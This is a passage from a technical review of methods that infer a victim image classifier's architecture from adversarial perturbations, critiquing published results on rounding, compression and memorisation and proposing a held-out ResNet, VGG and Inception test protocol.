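The estimator fails on the smallest perturbations of Tiny-ImageNet images. With $\ell_2$ PGD and a limit of 0.25, the parser's accuracy is 99.68% with the true perturbation and 35.68% with the estimate. For CW with $c = 1$, the accuracies are 89.35% and 35.29%. Tiny-ImageNet images normally have 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as CIFAR-10 images, so the same $\ell_2$ limit allows half as much change per value. An investigator with a small perturbation and no clean image may have no usable evidence, even if the parser is accurate on true perturbations.

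### Naming the architecture

To test whether the parser recognises an architecture, which the ResNet9 experiments cannot show, Yao and colleagues trained it on attacks against all 135 networks and had it predict all four attributes. The table shows the results for PGD on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Prediction | Guessing | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (5 options) | 20% | 84.58% | 96.13% |
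| Activation function (3) | 33.3% | 85.04% | 95.26% |
| Kernel size (3) | 33.3% | 88.18% | 97.55% |
| Sparsity (3) | 33.3% | 63.92% | 79.99% |
| Weighted average | 28.6% | 81.02% | 92.79% |
| All four correct | 0.74% | 46.05% | 73.11% |

Given the true perturbation, the parser identifies the architecture almost as reliably for other attacks, with accuracies of 97.85% for FGSM at the same limit, 99.64% for $\ell_2$ PGD with a limit of 0.5, and 97.30% for CW with $c = 1$. With estimated perturbations, accuracy varies much more between these attacks, at 95.68%, 81.41% and 64.11% respectively. On CIFAR-100, accuracy for PGD falls from 95.40% with true perturbations to 82.48% with estimates, while accuracy for CW falls from 96.23% to 51.80%. Yao and colleagues report these five-way results only for FGSM, PGD and CW. For the query attacks, the evidence covers only the other three attributes on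 ResNet9, so how well their perturbations reveal an architecture is unknown.

Adding architectures made the other attributes harder to identify. For PGD with the true perturbation, average accuracy on kernel size, activation function and sparsity was 95.07% when every victim was a ResNet9, and about 90.9% with all five architectures. With five architectures, the parser had to learn a more varied set of perturbations using the same shared layers. A larger parser might recover some of the lost accuracy.

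The version that Yao and colleagues published in 2025 adds a test with coarser labels. The parser predicts the family (ResNet or VGG) and, separately, whether the model has few or many layers, rather than choosing among five designs. With PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gets each label wrong about 1% of the time. Always answering "ResNet" would get the family wrong 40% of the time.

The low error rate for families suggests that most five-way errors confuse two members of the same family. If the two experiments are comparable and both use true perturbations, about 3.9% of five-way predictions are wrong but only about 1% are in the wrong family, so roughly three-quarters of the errors stay within the family. If errors were spread evenly over the other four designs, only 40% would stay within the family. This is encouraging for someone who needs only the family, although the parser had already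 trained on perturbations from all of these ResNets and VGGs.

All of these figures assume the split by clean image that the method section specifies. But the 2025 version also describes generating all the adversarial examples and then splitting them 80/20, which could mean a split by clean image or by individual adversarial example. Anyone reproducing the study should determine which split was used before comparing results.

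### What the average hides

The weighted average in the table is the main accuracy measure that Yao and colleagues use. It weights each attribute by its number of options:

$$\frac{N_1 a_1 + N_2 a_2 + \cdots}{N_1 + N_2 + \cdots}.$$

Here attribute $i$ has $N_i$ options, and the parser predicts it correctly in a share $a_i$ of the test cases. For true PGD perturbations this gives

$$\frac{5 \times 96.13 + 3 \times 95.26 + 3 \times 97.55 + 3 \times 79.99}{14} = 92.79\%.$$

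Guessing has an accuracy of $1/N_i$ on each attribute, so each attribute adds 1 to the numerator and the average is $4/14$, or 28.6%. The ResNet9 experiments leave out architecture, which raises the average for guessing to 33.3%. An average of 35%, for example, would be close to chance in the ResNet9 experiments but 6.4 points above chance for a parser that also predicts architecture.

The weighting gives architecture 36% of the total and each other attribute 21%. This makes little difference here, since the weighted average is 92.79% and the plain average is 92.2%. The greater problem is that either average can be high even when the parser is unreliable on one attribute, and this parser gets the sparsity wrong one time in five.

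The parser gets all four attributes of the victim model right for 73.11% of true perturbations and 46.05% of estimated ones, so a full description based on an estimate is wrong more often than right. Guessing one of the 135 combinations at random would be right 0.74% of the time. For CW attacks, the parser's accuracy on estimated perturbations is only 19.44%.

If errors on the four attributes were independent, the parser would get all four right about 71.5% of the time with true perturbations and 40.5% with estimated ones. The actual figures are higher, particularly for estimated perturbations, so errors tend to occur on the same images. This is plausibly because the estimator does badly on some photographs, such as highly textured ones, which makes all four predictions less accurate. If so, an investigator could use a measure of texture to identify less reliable predictions.

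Sparsity errors account for much of the shortfall. The parser predicts sparsity correctly 79.99% of the time with true perturbations and 63.92% with estimates, and it can't get all four attributes right more often than that. When it gets sparsity right, it also gets the other three right 91% of the time with true perturbations and 72% with estimates. An investigator who doesn't care how heavily a network was pruned should ignore the sparsity prediction and measure how often the other three are all correct.

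### Rounding and compression

Saving an altered image as an ordinary file rounds its colour values to multiples of 1/255. Yao and colleagues don't mention in their list of attack settings or the README whether they rounded the altered images before training and testing, so it is unclear how far their results apply to saved files.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks it should matter little. Rounding changes a value by at most half a grey level, and a perturbation with a limit of 8/255 moves many values by several levels. The $\ell_2$ attacks are more vulnerable. With a limit of 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image, the root-mean-square change per colour value is

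$$\frac{0.25 \times 255}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 1.15 \text{ grey levels}.$$

If the changes follow a normal distribution, rounding sets about a third of them to zero. The rounded perturbation has a correlation of about 0.97 with the original, so most of the pattern survives. On a 64-by-64 image, where the average change is about 0.58 levels, rounding sets about 62% of the changes to zero and lowers the correlation to about 0.89. Real perturbations probably have more very small values and a few larger ones, so rounding would probably set an even greater share to zero.

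The reported accuracies suggest that the true perturbations were not rounded. Rounding should have made the smallest perturbations the hardest to parse, but for $\ell_2$ PGD on ResNet9, the parser is 99.66% accurate with a limit of 0.25 and 99.26% with a limit of 1. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracies are 99.68% and 99.64%. This is not proof, because a parser might need only the part of the pattern that survives rounding. But the results for true $\ell_2$ perturbations may rely on differences in pixel values that are too small for any ordinary image file to store.

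Testing on unrounded images could also inflate an estimator's accuracy. The clean image consists of whole grey levels, so any fraction of a level in the altered image must come from the attack. Rounding the altered image to the nearest level and subtracting the result from the unrounded version would exactly recover every change smaller than half a level, without the clean image. On the 64-by-64 images above, that would be most of the perturbation. The near-chance results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that DnCNN did not learn to do this, but a more capable estimator might, and its accuracy would then fall sharply on real files.

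JPEG compression removes much more of the perturbation than rounding does. It divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, separates each block into patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. With the usual tables and a quality setting of 75, the step for the finest brightness pattern is 50, so a strength below 25 becomes zero. A noise-like perturbation that changes every colour value by 8 levels typically alters the strength of each brightness pattern by about 5 to 8. In a smooth part of a photograph, where the finest pattern is almost absent, compression will therefore erase nearly all of what the attack added to that pattern. Some of the perturbation can survive in the coarsest patterns, where the steps are between 5 and 8.

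The two-pixel traces of stride and pooling would therefore disappear before broader ones, such as the smoothness of the gradient. Yao and colleagues vary the attack, the victim models and the dataset, but not the file format, so how much would be lost is unknown.

A builder can save every altered image in the format the investigator expects to receive, reload it, and then train the estimator and the parser. The estimator's training target should still be the perturbation before saving, because the difference between a compressed image and its clean original also includes compression damage. Repeating the test with unrounded images, PNG files and JPEG files at several quality settings would show how much of the accuracy depends on detail that is lost when an image is saved.

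## Checking that the parser has learned architectures, not individual networks

Yao and colleagues tested their parser on new images, but they computed the attacks on the same 135 networks they had used to generate the training data.

A parser could do well on such a test without having learned anything about architectures. Suppose every trained network leaves its own quirk in the perturbations computed on it, such as a slight texture that depends on its final weights. The parser could learn 135 quirks and the four labels that go with each. It would then correctly label a new perturbation with a familiar quirk as, say, "VGG11, 5-by-5 filters, tanh, no pruning", but it would have no basis for labeling a perturbation from a VGG11 that somebody else had trained.

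A parser that had only memorised individual networks would still be useful against an attacker who downloads popular ready-made weights, because the investigator can download the same file and add it to the collection. It would be useless against an attacker who trains a network from scratch. Checking whether the parser has learned architectures or only memorised networks requires a held-out network test, in which it must identify the architecture from attacks computed on networks absent from its training data.

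### One network for each combination

The collection seems to contain only one trained network for each combination of architecture, kernel size, activation function and sparsity. Yao and colleagues list one test accuracy per combination. The README from the MSU OPTML Group lists five run options, for the pipeline stage, the graphics cards, the number of parallel jobs, the denoiser and a dry run. None of them sets a random seed or trains a victim model more than once. The scripts could still do either internally, so anyone who reuses the code should check them.

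The 135 networks may be only 45 independently trained networks and two pruned versions of each. Yao and colleagues do not say whether they made the sparse networks by pruning the dense ones in the collection, but training others only to prune them would be wasteful. They probably trained the networks further after pruning. The ResNet18 with tanh and 7-by-7 filters classifies 81.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when dense and 85.1% with 62.5% of its weights removed, and pruning alone would be unlikely to produce that gain.

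Because there is only one network per combination of attributes, naming all four attributes identifies the individual network. The parser does this for 73.11% of true perturbations from $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a limit of 8/255, and for 96.89% from $\ell_2$ PGD with a limit of 0.5, so it can tell most of the individual networks apart. It might do so by detecting four general properties or a single quirk of each network, and its score on the standard test would be the same either way.

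The parser's mistakes are weak evidence that it has learned more than the quirks of individual networks. For the $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks, the error rates for architecture, activation function and kernel size add up to 11.1%, and at least 6.9% of predictions contain one or more of these errors. Those predictions therefore get at most 1.6 of the three attributes wrong on average. If the parser had confused the victim with a randomly chosen network from outside its pruning group, the average would have been 2.2. So the parser tends to get some attributes right even when it gets others wrong, as it would if separately trained networks of similar design left similar traces. But the parser predicts each attribute with a separate head. When several networks are plausible matches, each head can pick the value most of them share, which would also keep the number of errors down.

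### Changing the attack but not the networks

Yao and colleagues also tested the parser on attacks unlike those it had trained on. In most of these experiments, the parser had the true perturbation and the victims were the same 27 ResNet9 networks, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

The parser was much less accurate when the perturbation limit in testing differed from the one in training. A parser trained and tested on $\ell_\infty$ PGD at a single limit was right 91% to 96% of the time. When the two limits were adjacent in the series 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, accuracy was between 47% and 75%. When one was 4/255 and the other 16/255, accuracy was 35% in one direction and 40% in the other, hardly better than guessing.

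Some of this loss may come from scale alone. At 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the attack took ten steps, each an eighth of the limit. If the networks were linear near the image, the largest perturbation would be exactly four times the smallest. A small convolutional network trained only on perturbations of one size can respond quite differently to the same pattern at four times that size. Yao and colleagues do not describe rescaling the perturbations. Dividing each perturbation by its length before passing it to the parser would show how much of the loss comes from scale and how much from changes in the gradient along the attack's path.

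The number of steps had very little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 93.5% and 95.1% for every combination of 10, 20, 40 or 80 steps in training and testing. Step size mattered somewhat more. Accuracy fell to about 89% with the worst mismatch, between step sizes of 1/255 and 2.5/255.

The results vary most across attack algorithms. The table shows a selection, with the training attack on the left and the test attack along the top. The last row is for a parser trained on a mixture of $\ell_\infty$ PGD, $\ell_2$ PGD, CW and ZO-signSGD.

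| Trained on | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | FGSM | CW | PGD, $\ell_2$ | NES | Square, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 95.0% | 64.9% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 33.6% |
| FGSM | 85.4% | 96.8% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| CW | 82.6% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 62.2% | 32.8% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 51.0% | 48.5% | 64.7% | 99.6% | 41.5% | 32.6% |
| NES | 53.6% | 52.9% | 54.3% | 66.5% | 83.3% | 33.5% |
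| Square, $\ell_\infty$ | 40.1% | 40.0% | 34.5% | 35.0% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Mixture | 96.4% | 94.9% | 97.6% | 99.7% | 88.2% | 33.4% |

Yao and colleagues sort the attacks into three groups: the gradient-based $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_2$ attacks, and the two that estimate gradients from queries. A parser's accuracy carries over from one attack to another within each group, most clearly in the last. A parser trained on NES is right 83.9% of the time on ZO-signSGD, and one trained on ZO-signSGD is right 83.1% of the time on NES.

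The other two groups are less clear-cut. A parser trained on FGSM does much better on PGD than a parser trained on PGD does on FGSM. And a parser trained on CW, supposedly a member of the $\ell_2$ group, does well on every gradient-based attack, including 90.9% on the $\ell_\infty$ version of AutoAttack. CW perturbations vary in size, so a parser trained on them cannot rely on one particular scale. This would explain why it does well on so many attacks, and it fits the idea that scale causes much of the failure elsewhere.

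The parser trained on the mixture did better still, reaching 94.9% on FGSM and 88.2% on NES, although neither attack was in its training data. On NES it even beat the parser trained on NES itself. Square is the exception. Parsers trained on other attacks score between 32% and 37% on the two Square attacks, no better than guessing. Yao and colleagues found the same overall pattern with estimated perturbations.

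A parser that succeeds on an attack algorithm it has never encountered must be detecting something that several algorithms take from the victim model, so it cannot depend entirely on features peculiar to one algorithm. However, these experiments cannot show whether the parser has memorised individual networks, because the networks never change. A quirk in a network's gradient would pass into FGSM, PGD and CW perturbations as easily as a sign of its kernel size would. The parser's failures don't help distinguish the two either, since a change of scale could hide either kind of trace.

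### Changing the networks

In two experiments by Yao and colleagues, the parser did face networks that were missing from its training data. It did badly in both.

In the first, they trained a parser on attacks against one architecture, say ResNet9, and tested it on attacks against the same architecture and against others. The parser had to predict the kernel size, activation function and sparsity, which took the same values in the training and test sets. For FGSM, PGD and CW attacks, accuracy was high when the architectures matched and dropped sharply when they didn't.

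Memorisation would produce this result, since the test data would contain none of the quirks the parser had learned. But a parser that had not memorised individual networks could produce it too. A 7-by-7 filter may leave one texture in a ResNet, where shortcuts carry part of the gradient around it, and another in a VGG, where the whole gradient has to pass through it. A parser that had learned the first texture would miss the second. The experiment does show that this parser, trained on a single architecture, did not learn signs of kernel size or activation function that hold across architectures.

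Training on several architectures restored the accuracy. Yao and colleagues take this as a reason to include more architectures in the training data, which is sensible in practice. But the result is weak evidence about memorisation, because adding an architecture to the training data presumably also adds the same networks that are used in the test. The experiment also doesn't test whether a parser trained on some ResNets and VGGs can recognise the family of a ResNet it has not seen, which an investigator would want to know first.

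In the second experiment, described earlier, accuracy did not carry over between ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet9 networks. A change in the pattern of the gradients could explain this, but so could memorisation. The robust networks have the same attributes as the ordinary ones but different weights, and a parser that had memorised the ordinary networks would fail on any network with new weights, regardless of the training method. Yao and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by also testing the parser on ordinary networks retrained from new seeds. If the parser was accurate on those, adversarial training would be the cause of the failure.

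### Copies altered so that they can be traced

Memorisation can explain the parser's results only if individual networks with the same architecture leave different traces. In 2023, Fang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* that such traces can exist, although the team introduced them deliberately.

They imagine a seller who distributes copies of one classifier to several buyers. A malicious buyer computes adversarial examples on one copy and uses them against the others, for instance by defacing a road sign that other people's cars will pass. Buyers can only submit images and see the resulting class. The seller has full access to every copy and wants to know which one the attacker used.

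Each copy adds the output of a small second network, the tracer, to that of the main classifier:

$$M_i(x) = C(x) + \alpha \, T_i(x).$$

Every copy has the same main classifier $C$, and $\alpha$ sets the tracer's influence. Fang and colleagues trained the tracer to be easy to attack. The training objective pushes the tracer's outputs for an image and a slightly noisy version of it to point in clearly different directions, 75° apart in the main experiments. A small change to the image therefore changes the tracer's output a lot, so an attack on the copy will tend to work by changing that output.

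The copies differ only in how the tracer's outputs connect to the classes. Fang and colleagues trained one tracer and then permuted its outputs, so that the value added to "cat" in one copy might be added to "truck" in another. An attack that makes the first copy predict "cat" raises a tracer output that is added to a different class in each of the other copies.

To trace an adversarial example, the seller runs it through all the copies and notes the two highest-scoring classes in each. The first is probably the attacker's and the second is probably the correct one. The seller suspects the copy whose tracer scores the first class above the second by the widest margin.

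With five copies, guessing would be right 20% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.15$, tracing was right for 90.2% to 98.0% of examples across four attacks that use only the predicted class, three image collections, and main classifiers from the ResNet and VGG families. The tracer lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. With ten copies of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, tracing accuracy was still above 96%.

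Many of the examples were easy to trace because they fooled only the copy they came from. The seller could have found the source by submitting them to every copy and seeing which one gave the wrong answer. With HopSkipJump, one of the four attacks, 892 of 1,000 examples fooled only their source, and the method traced all of them. It traced 75% of the 108 that transferred to other copies. With another attack, QEBA, it traced 94% of the 342 that transferred. A seller investigating an attack on a second buyer would have only examples that transferred, so these lower figures are the relevant ones.

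An attacker with two copies could hide the source fairly well. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 50.0% when Fang and colleagues computed examples that had to fool two copies at once. It rose back to 97.5% after they gave each copy its own main classifier, trained so that its gradients pointed in a different direction from those of the other copies.

The study shows that adversarial examples can carry a trace of their source network that does not come from its architecture. In the main experiments, the copies have the same architecture and even the same weights, yet their adversarial examples can still be traced to the copy that produced them. A high score at identifying source networks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that adversarial examples contain any information about architecture.

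Fang and colleagues' work does not show that ordinary networks leave traces like this. When they reduced the angle in the tracer's training objective from 75° to 15°, which made the tracer much harder to attack, accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 31.8%. The method depends on a weakness deliberately built into the tracer. The seller also needs all the candidate models, because detecting the trace involves running them, whereas a parser has only the perturbation. Two ResNets trained from different seeds differ in every weight, far more than these copies do, but Fang and colleagues did not examine whether that difference forms a pattern that a parser could recognise on a new image.

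### Tests that would separate the explanations

Four tests would help show whether the parser has learned architectures or memorised individual networks. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues report any of them. Joshi and colleagues used separate recordings for training and testing, but the same four speech models. The nearest precedent is an experiment by Oh and colleagues, who recognised the families of held-out ImageNet networks, but from the networks' outputs rather than from perturbations.

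The builder can test the parser without new victim models by removing some attribute combinations from the training data and checking whether the parser still identifies their architecture. A dense network and its pruned versions have to be removed together, because the parser could otherwise identify a held-out pruned network by its resemblance to the dense one.

If the builder removes one ResNet9 and its two relatives, the training data have 24 ResNet9 networks and 27 of every other architecture, so a parser with no evidence will be biased against the correct answer. It is better to remove the same combination of kernel size and activation function from all five architectures, for example every network with ReLU and 3-by-3 filters. That leaves 120 networks for training, 24 of each architecture, and 15 for testing. Nine rounds would cover the whole grid.

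A parser that had only memorised individual networks should score about 20% on architecture. A score well above that would mean that separately trained networks with the same architecture leave a common trace in their adversarial examples. A low score is harder to interpret, since the parser might recognise a ResNet9 with eight of the nine pairs of kernel size and activation function and still fail on the ninth.

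**Telling two seeds apart.** The test that takes the least compute to check whether memorisation is a concern uses two networks with the same architecture. The builder trains both with identical settings except for the seed, then trains a parser to identify which network a perturbation came from. The clean images must again differ between training and testing. If the parser does no better than 50%, it cannot detect differences between networks of this design, and memorisation cannot explain the published accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, memorisation is possible but not proven, because perturbations could contain traces of both the individual network and its architecture. The builder should repeat the test with several pairs, since any one pair may be unusually similar or different.

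In a test that shuffles labels between whole networks, the builder gives each network a random architecture label and keeps it for all of that network's perturbations, in training and in testing. Success with these false labels would not prove memorisation in the existing grid, even though the labels are unrelated to design. A parser that had learned all four attributes perfectly could identify each network by its combination of attributes and then learn which false label goes with it. Going by the 73.11% above, it could get at least that share of the false labels right without detecting any quirks of individual networks.

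The shuffle becomes informative once the collection has networks trained from two seeds for every combination, and the two networks receive different false labels. A parser that detects only the design would then have to guess between two labels, and would be right at most half the time. Any accuracy above that must come from recognising individual networks. Shuffling the labels image by image would not work, because it would leave no consistent rule to learn and any parser would score at chance on new images.

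**Retraining the victim models.** This is the most direct test. The builder trains every architecture again from new seeds, computes the same attacks on the new networks, and gives the results to a parser that has seen only the old ones. If $a_{\text{old}}$ is the accuracy on familiar networks, $a_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy on retrained ones and $g$ the accuracy of guessing, then

$$\frac{a_{\text{new}} - g}{a_{\text{old}} - g}$$

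is the share of the parser's skill that survives. For example, if accuracy on the five architectures fell from 96% to 58%, half of the skill would remain. The parser would have learned something about architectures, but an investigator who relied on the 96% would be badly misled.

A share near zero would mean that this parser hasn't learned architectures, but not that architectures leave no trace. Training favours whichever clue is easiest to learn, and when each combination has only one network, that clue may be the network's own quirk. With ten seeds for each combination, the parser would have to memorise ten quirks instead of one, so any feature common to all ten networks would become relatively more useful. The builder should therefore repeat the test with more seeds in the training data. If the share rises as seeds are added, the architecture leaves a trace and the first parser had too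 few examples to find it. If the share stays near zero even with many seeds, either there is no trace or the parser is too simple to detect it.

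## A test across ResNet, VGG and Inception

The easiest way to test a parser on all three families would be to attack one published network from each. The parser could probably tell the perturbations apart, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to architecture. Published networks take images of different sizes, for example. PyTorch's *inception_v3* reference page gives the input size as 299 by 299 pixels, "in contrast to the other models". ResNet and VGG normally take 224 by 224.

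### Differences that come with published weights

Suppose a builder attacks each network at its usual input size, then shrinks the Inception images to 224 by 224 so that the parser receives a single size. FGSM perturbations from ResNet and VGG consist almost entirely of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Shrinking averages neighbouring values, so the Inception perturbations would contain many values in between, and a parser could recognise them by that alone. Shrinking also changes texture. A pattern that repeated every two pixels would have to repeat every 1.5 pixels, which is too fine for the grid, so it would either blur away or reappear as a false pattern repeating every three pixels, depending on the resizing method.

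The builder could instead keep every image at 224 by 224 and enlarge it to 299 by 299 as the first step inside the Inception network. The perturbations would then all have the same dimensions, but the enlargement would add its own texture. In bilinear enlargement, each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest original ones. Because 299/224 is very close to 4/3, the weights repeat about every three original pixels. If the gradients at the enlarged pixels are independent and have variance 1, the gradient variance along one dimension is about 0.92 at two of every three original pixels and 0.78 at the third. In two dimensions, the highest variance is about 1.4 times the lowest. A strided convolution causes the same kind of unevenness, but this unevenness comes from the resizing rather than from Inception.

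Such a clue could help an investigator as long as attackers use Inception at its default input size. But a parser that relied on it would miss an Inception trained at 224 pixels, and could misclassify a ResNet trained at 299 as an Inception.

The solution is to use one image size for every network, with no resizing between the saved image and the network. PyTorch's Inception-v3 accepts any image of at least 75 by 75 pixels, so it can take images of 224 by 224. Wang and colleagues did this in their transfer benchmark, shrinking all their photographs from 299 by 299 to 224 by 224 even though they tested Inception-v3. Shrinking the clean photographs before the attack is harmless because it affects every family in the same way.

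The networks also differ in colour scaling. PyTorch's standard preparation subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, but Inception-v3 then needs its input converted to the form used in its original training. According to PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3*, a setting does this by default for pretrained weights. With this setting off, the network receives images with about 2.2 times the contrast it learned from, which could distort its gradients. The builder should leave the setting on for published weights and, as with any mixed collection, apply the attack's limit to the original pixel values. For newly trained networks, the builder can use the same scaling throughout.

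A parser could also learn to predict "VGG" whenever it detects no batch normalisation, because ResNet and Inception-v3 have it and the original VGG does not. Training the parser on the version of VGG with batch normalisation avoids this, and the original version can be kept for a later test. The builder must also put every network into evaluation mode before attacking it. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each image using statistics from the whole batch, so a perturbation would depend on the other images in the batch. Dropout, which VGG and Inception normally use, would add random noise.

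Finally, published networks differ in how they were trained. PyTorch's developers took the Inception-v3 weights from the original paper but trained the ResNets and VGGs themselves, so a parser that separates Inception from the others may only be detecting the difference in training. Inception is also often trained with an auxiliary branch, a second classifier attached partway through the network. To remove these differences, the builder has to train every network from scratch with the same recipe and dropout, and without auxiliary branches.

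### An existing study with Inception

In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) attacked Inception-v3, ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 with FGSM, PGD and CW. Neither Dotter and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues attacked an Inception network. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet101 to identify both the attack and the victim from the altered image. On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, it identified the correct combination of attack and victim, out of 15, 97.90% of the time according to their table of results (their text gives 95.78%). Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. Accuracy was highest for Inception-v3, at 99.42%, and lowest for VGG19, at 95.17%. The classifier's outputs for VGG16 and VGG19 overlapped slightly, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the two networks' similar structure.

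They then built a classifier that separately predicts the attack, its settings and the victim. It identified the victim 97.84% of the time, compared with 83.22% for their reproduction of the MITRE study's much smaller classifier, trained on the same ImageNet task. The classifier's size therefore seems to matter a good deal on large photographs.

The victims were ready-made networks, one of each design, so the high accuracy doesn't show that either classifier had learned to recognise families. The attacks were also unusually strong. The limits for FGSM and PGD ran from 10/255 to 200/255 in equal steps, so half of them allowed a colour value to change by more than 40% of its full range. Perturbations that large are plainly visible and should be much easier to parse than those with a limit of 8/255.

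Two details of the data could also have raised the scores. Guo and colleagues made 54,000 adversarial examples from at most 50,000 photographs, so they must have used some photographs more than once, and when describing the split they don't say whether the same photograph could be in both the training and the test data. They also don't explain how they fitted images to Inception's usual input size. This matters most for their MNIST experiment, because the standard Inception-v3 cannot process a 28-by-28 image unless the image is enlarged or the network is altered.

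### The proposed design

This protocol is a proposal and has no results yet. The victim models train on about 130,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, most of which have 1,300 training photographs each. ImageNet's validation set has another 50 photographs per class, and these 5,000 are the clean images for the attacks. Of these, 4,000 are for training the parser and 1,000 are for testing it. The builder crops and shrinks every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels once, before any network uses it.

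CIFAR-10 would take less compute, but its images are too small for the standard Inception-v3. Versions of Inception for CIFAR-10 exist, but they change filter sizes and strides, which are among the features most likely to leave a trace in adversarial examples.

Each family has 20 network instances, ten of each of two designs: ResNet18 and ResNet34, VGG11 and VGG16 with batch normalisation, and Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. All 60 start from different random weights and train for 90 epochs with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size. In each family, ten instances provide training data for the parser and the other ten are for testing. If one family is more accurate than another, the builder can stop training some of its networks early so that the accuracies overlap.

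Every network faces the same three attacks:

- PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, in ten steps of 2/255.
- PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.5, in ten steps of 0.7. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, and $\sqrt{49} = 7$, so this limit allows the same average change per value as 0.5 does on CIFAR-10.
- Square with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and exactly 1,000 queries per image. The attack continues even after it succeeds, because otherwise a family that is easier to fool would have perturbations made with fewer queries.

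The builder rounds every altered image, saves it as a PNG file and subtracts the clean photograph to obtain the parser's input. This tests the parser under favourable conditions. If the parser works, the builder can repeat the tests with a perturbation estimator.

The test includes Square partly to help catch data leaks. Yao and colleagues' parser was only slightly better than guessing on this attack, so if a new parser identifies families as accurately from Square as from PGD, its builder should look for a leak before believing the result.

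The compute required is easiest to estimate in gradient evaluations, where one evaluation is a forward and a backward pass for one image. A query needs only the forward pass, so it counts as about a third of an evaluation.

| Step | Calculation | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the victim models | 60 networks × 130,000 photographs × 90 passes | 702 million |
| Both PGD attacks | 60 networks × 5,000 photographs × 10 steps × 2 | 6 million |
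| Square | 60 networks × 5,000 photographs × 1,000 queries ÷ 3 | 100 million |
| Total | | 808 million |

One graphics card would need a little over nine days at an average of 1,000 evaluations per second. Training the parser adds little to this. Training the victim models takes 87% of the compute, so doubling the number of networks would nearly double the total, while including another gradient-based attack would add almost nothing.

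### Four tests of increasing difficulty

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution*, faced a similar problem with image generators. An earlier classifier's features clearly separated the generators in its training data. But when Yang and colleagues gave it images from generators with the same architectures but a different seed, loss function or training set, the features for different architectures mixed together. They therefore tested their own classifier on such changes. For one architecture, ProGAN, they trained it on images from a generator with one seed and tested it on images from generators with nine other seeds. Further tests used generators with different loss functions, fine-tuned copies, and generators trained on different pictures.

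The proposed tests for adversarial examples follow the same idea.

1. **New images.** The parser trains on attacks against five instances of each of the six designs, 30 networks in all. The test uses the same networks but the 1,000 photographs set aside. The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that accuracy should be high, so a low score would point to a fault in the data or a parser that is too small.
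2. **New seeds.** The same parser is tested on the other 30 networks, again with the 1,000 new photographs. The designs are familiar, but the weights are not.
3. **A new depth.** A new parser trains on all ten instances of ResNet18, VGG11 and Inception-v3, and the test uses ResNet34, VGG16 and Inception-v4. The builder then swaps the two groups and repeats the test. No additional victim models are needed, because this is only a different division of the same 60.
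4. **Public weights.** A final parser trains on all 60 networks, and the test uses networks that other people trained and published.

The new-depth test is harder for Inception than for the other families. ResNet18 and ResNet34 use the same kind of block, as do VGG11 and VGG16, but Inception-v4 is both deeper than Inception-v3 and arranged differently. Poor results for Inception alone therefore wouldn't show that it leaves a weaker trace in adversarial examples.

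For the public-weights test, the builder attacks the same 1,000 photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. The networks should include VGGs without batch normalisation, deeper ResNets and GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. GoogLeNet is especially informative because it starts with a 7-by-7 convolution with a stride of 2 and a 3-by-3 max-pooling step, as ResNet does. If the parser classifies GoogLeNet as a ResNet, it is probably relying on these first layers.

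The timm software library has at least seven sets of public weights for ResNet18 alone, while Inception has far fewer, so the builder should report accuracy separately for each family. Two libraries may distribute the same Inception network under different names; PyTorch, for example, distributes weights from the original paper. Such copies should count as one network.

Yang and colleagues divided pictures of faces into a grid of 16 patches, trained a classifier on patches from one position, and tested it on patches from all 16. When the classifier had to distinguish four architectures, its accuracy was above 90% at every position. When it had to distinguish four ProGANs that differed only in their seed, accuracy dropped sharply away from the training position. They concluded that architecture leaves the same trace across the whole picture, while the traces of individual weights vary by region.

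A builder could try the patch experiment on perturbations, but its conclusion may not carry over. In the experiment's pictures, eyes and mouths tend to appear in the same places, so position is linked to content. ImageNet photographs are not aligned in this way, and a convolutional classifier applies the same filters everywhere, so a quirk of one network's first-layer filters could appear across the whole perturbation. The patch experiment cannot replace tests on retrained networks.

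### Two simple baselines and an unfamiliar network

Two simple classifiers should be evaluated on the same tests as the parser. The first receives only the size of each perturbation, measured as its $\ell_2$ length and its largest value. On $\ell_2$ PGD, nearly every perturbation has the same length, but the largest value depends on how concentrated the gradient is in a few pixels, which may differ between networks. On $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the largest value nearly always equals the limit, but the length depends on how many values reach that limit. This classifier could therefore do better than chance on either attack.

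The second classifier receives only the frequency spectrum. The builder computes the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each perturbation, squares the magnitudes, averages them within each cell of a 16 by 16 grid of frequency bands, and divides by the total to remove the effect of the perturbation's overall size. The resulting 256 numbers describe how coarse or fine the perturbation is in each direction, but not where anything is in the image. A logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) can then use them to predict the family.

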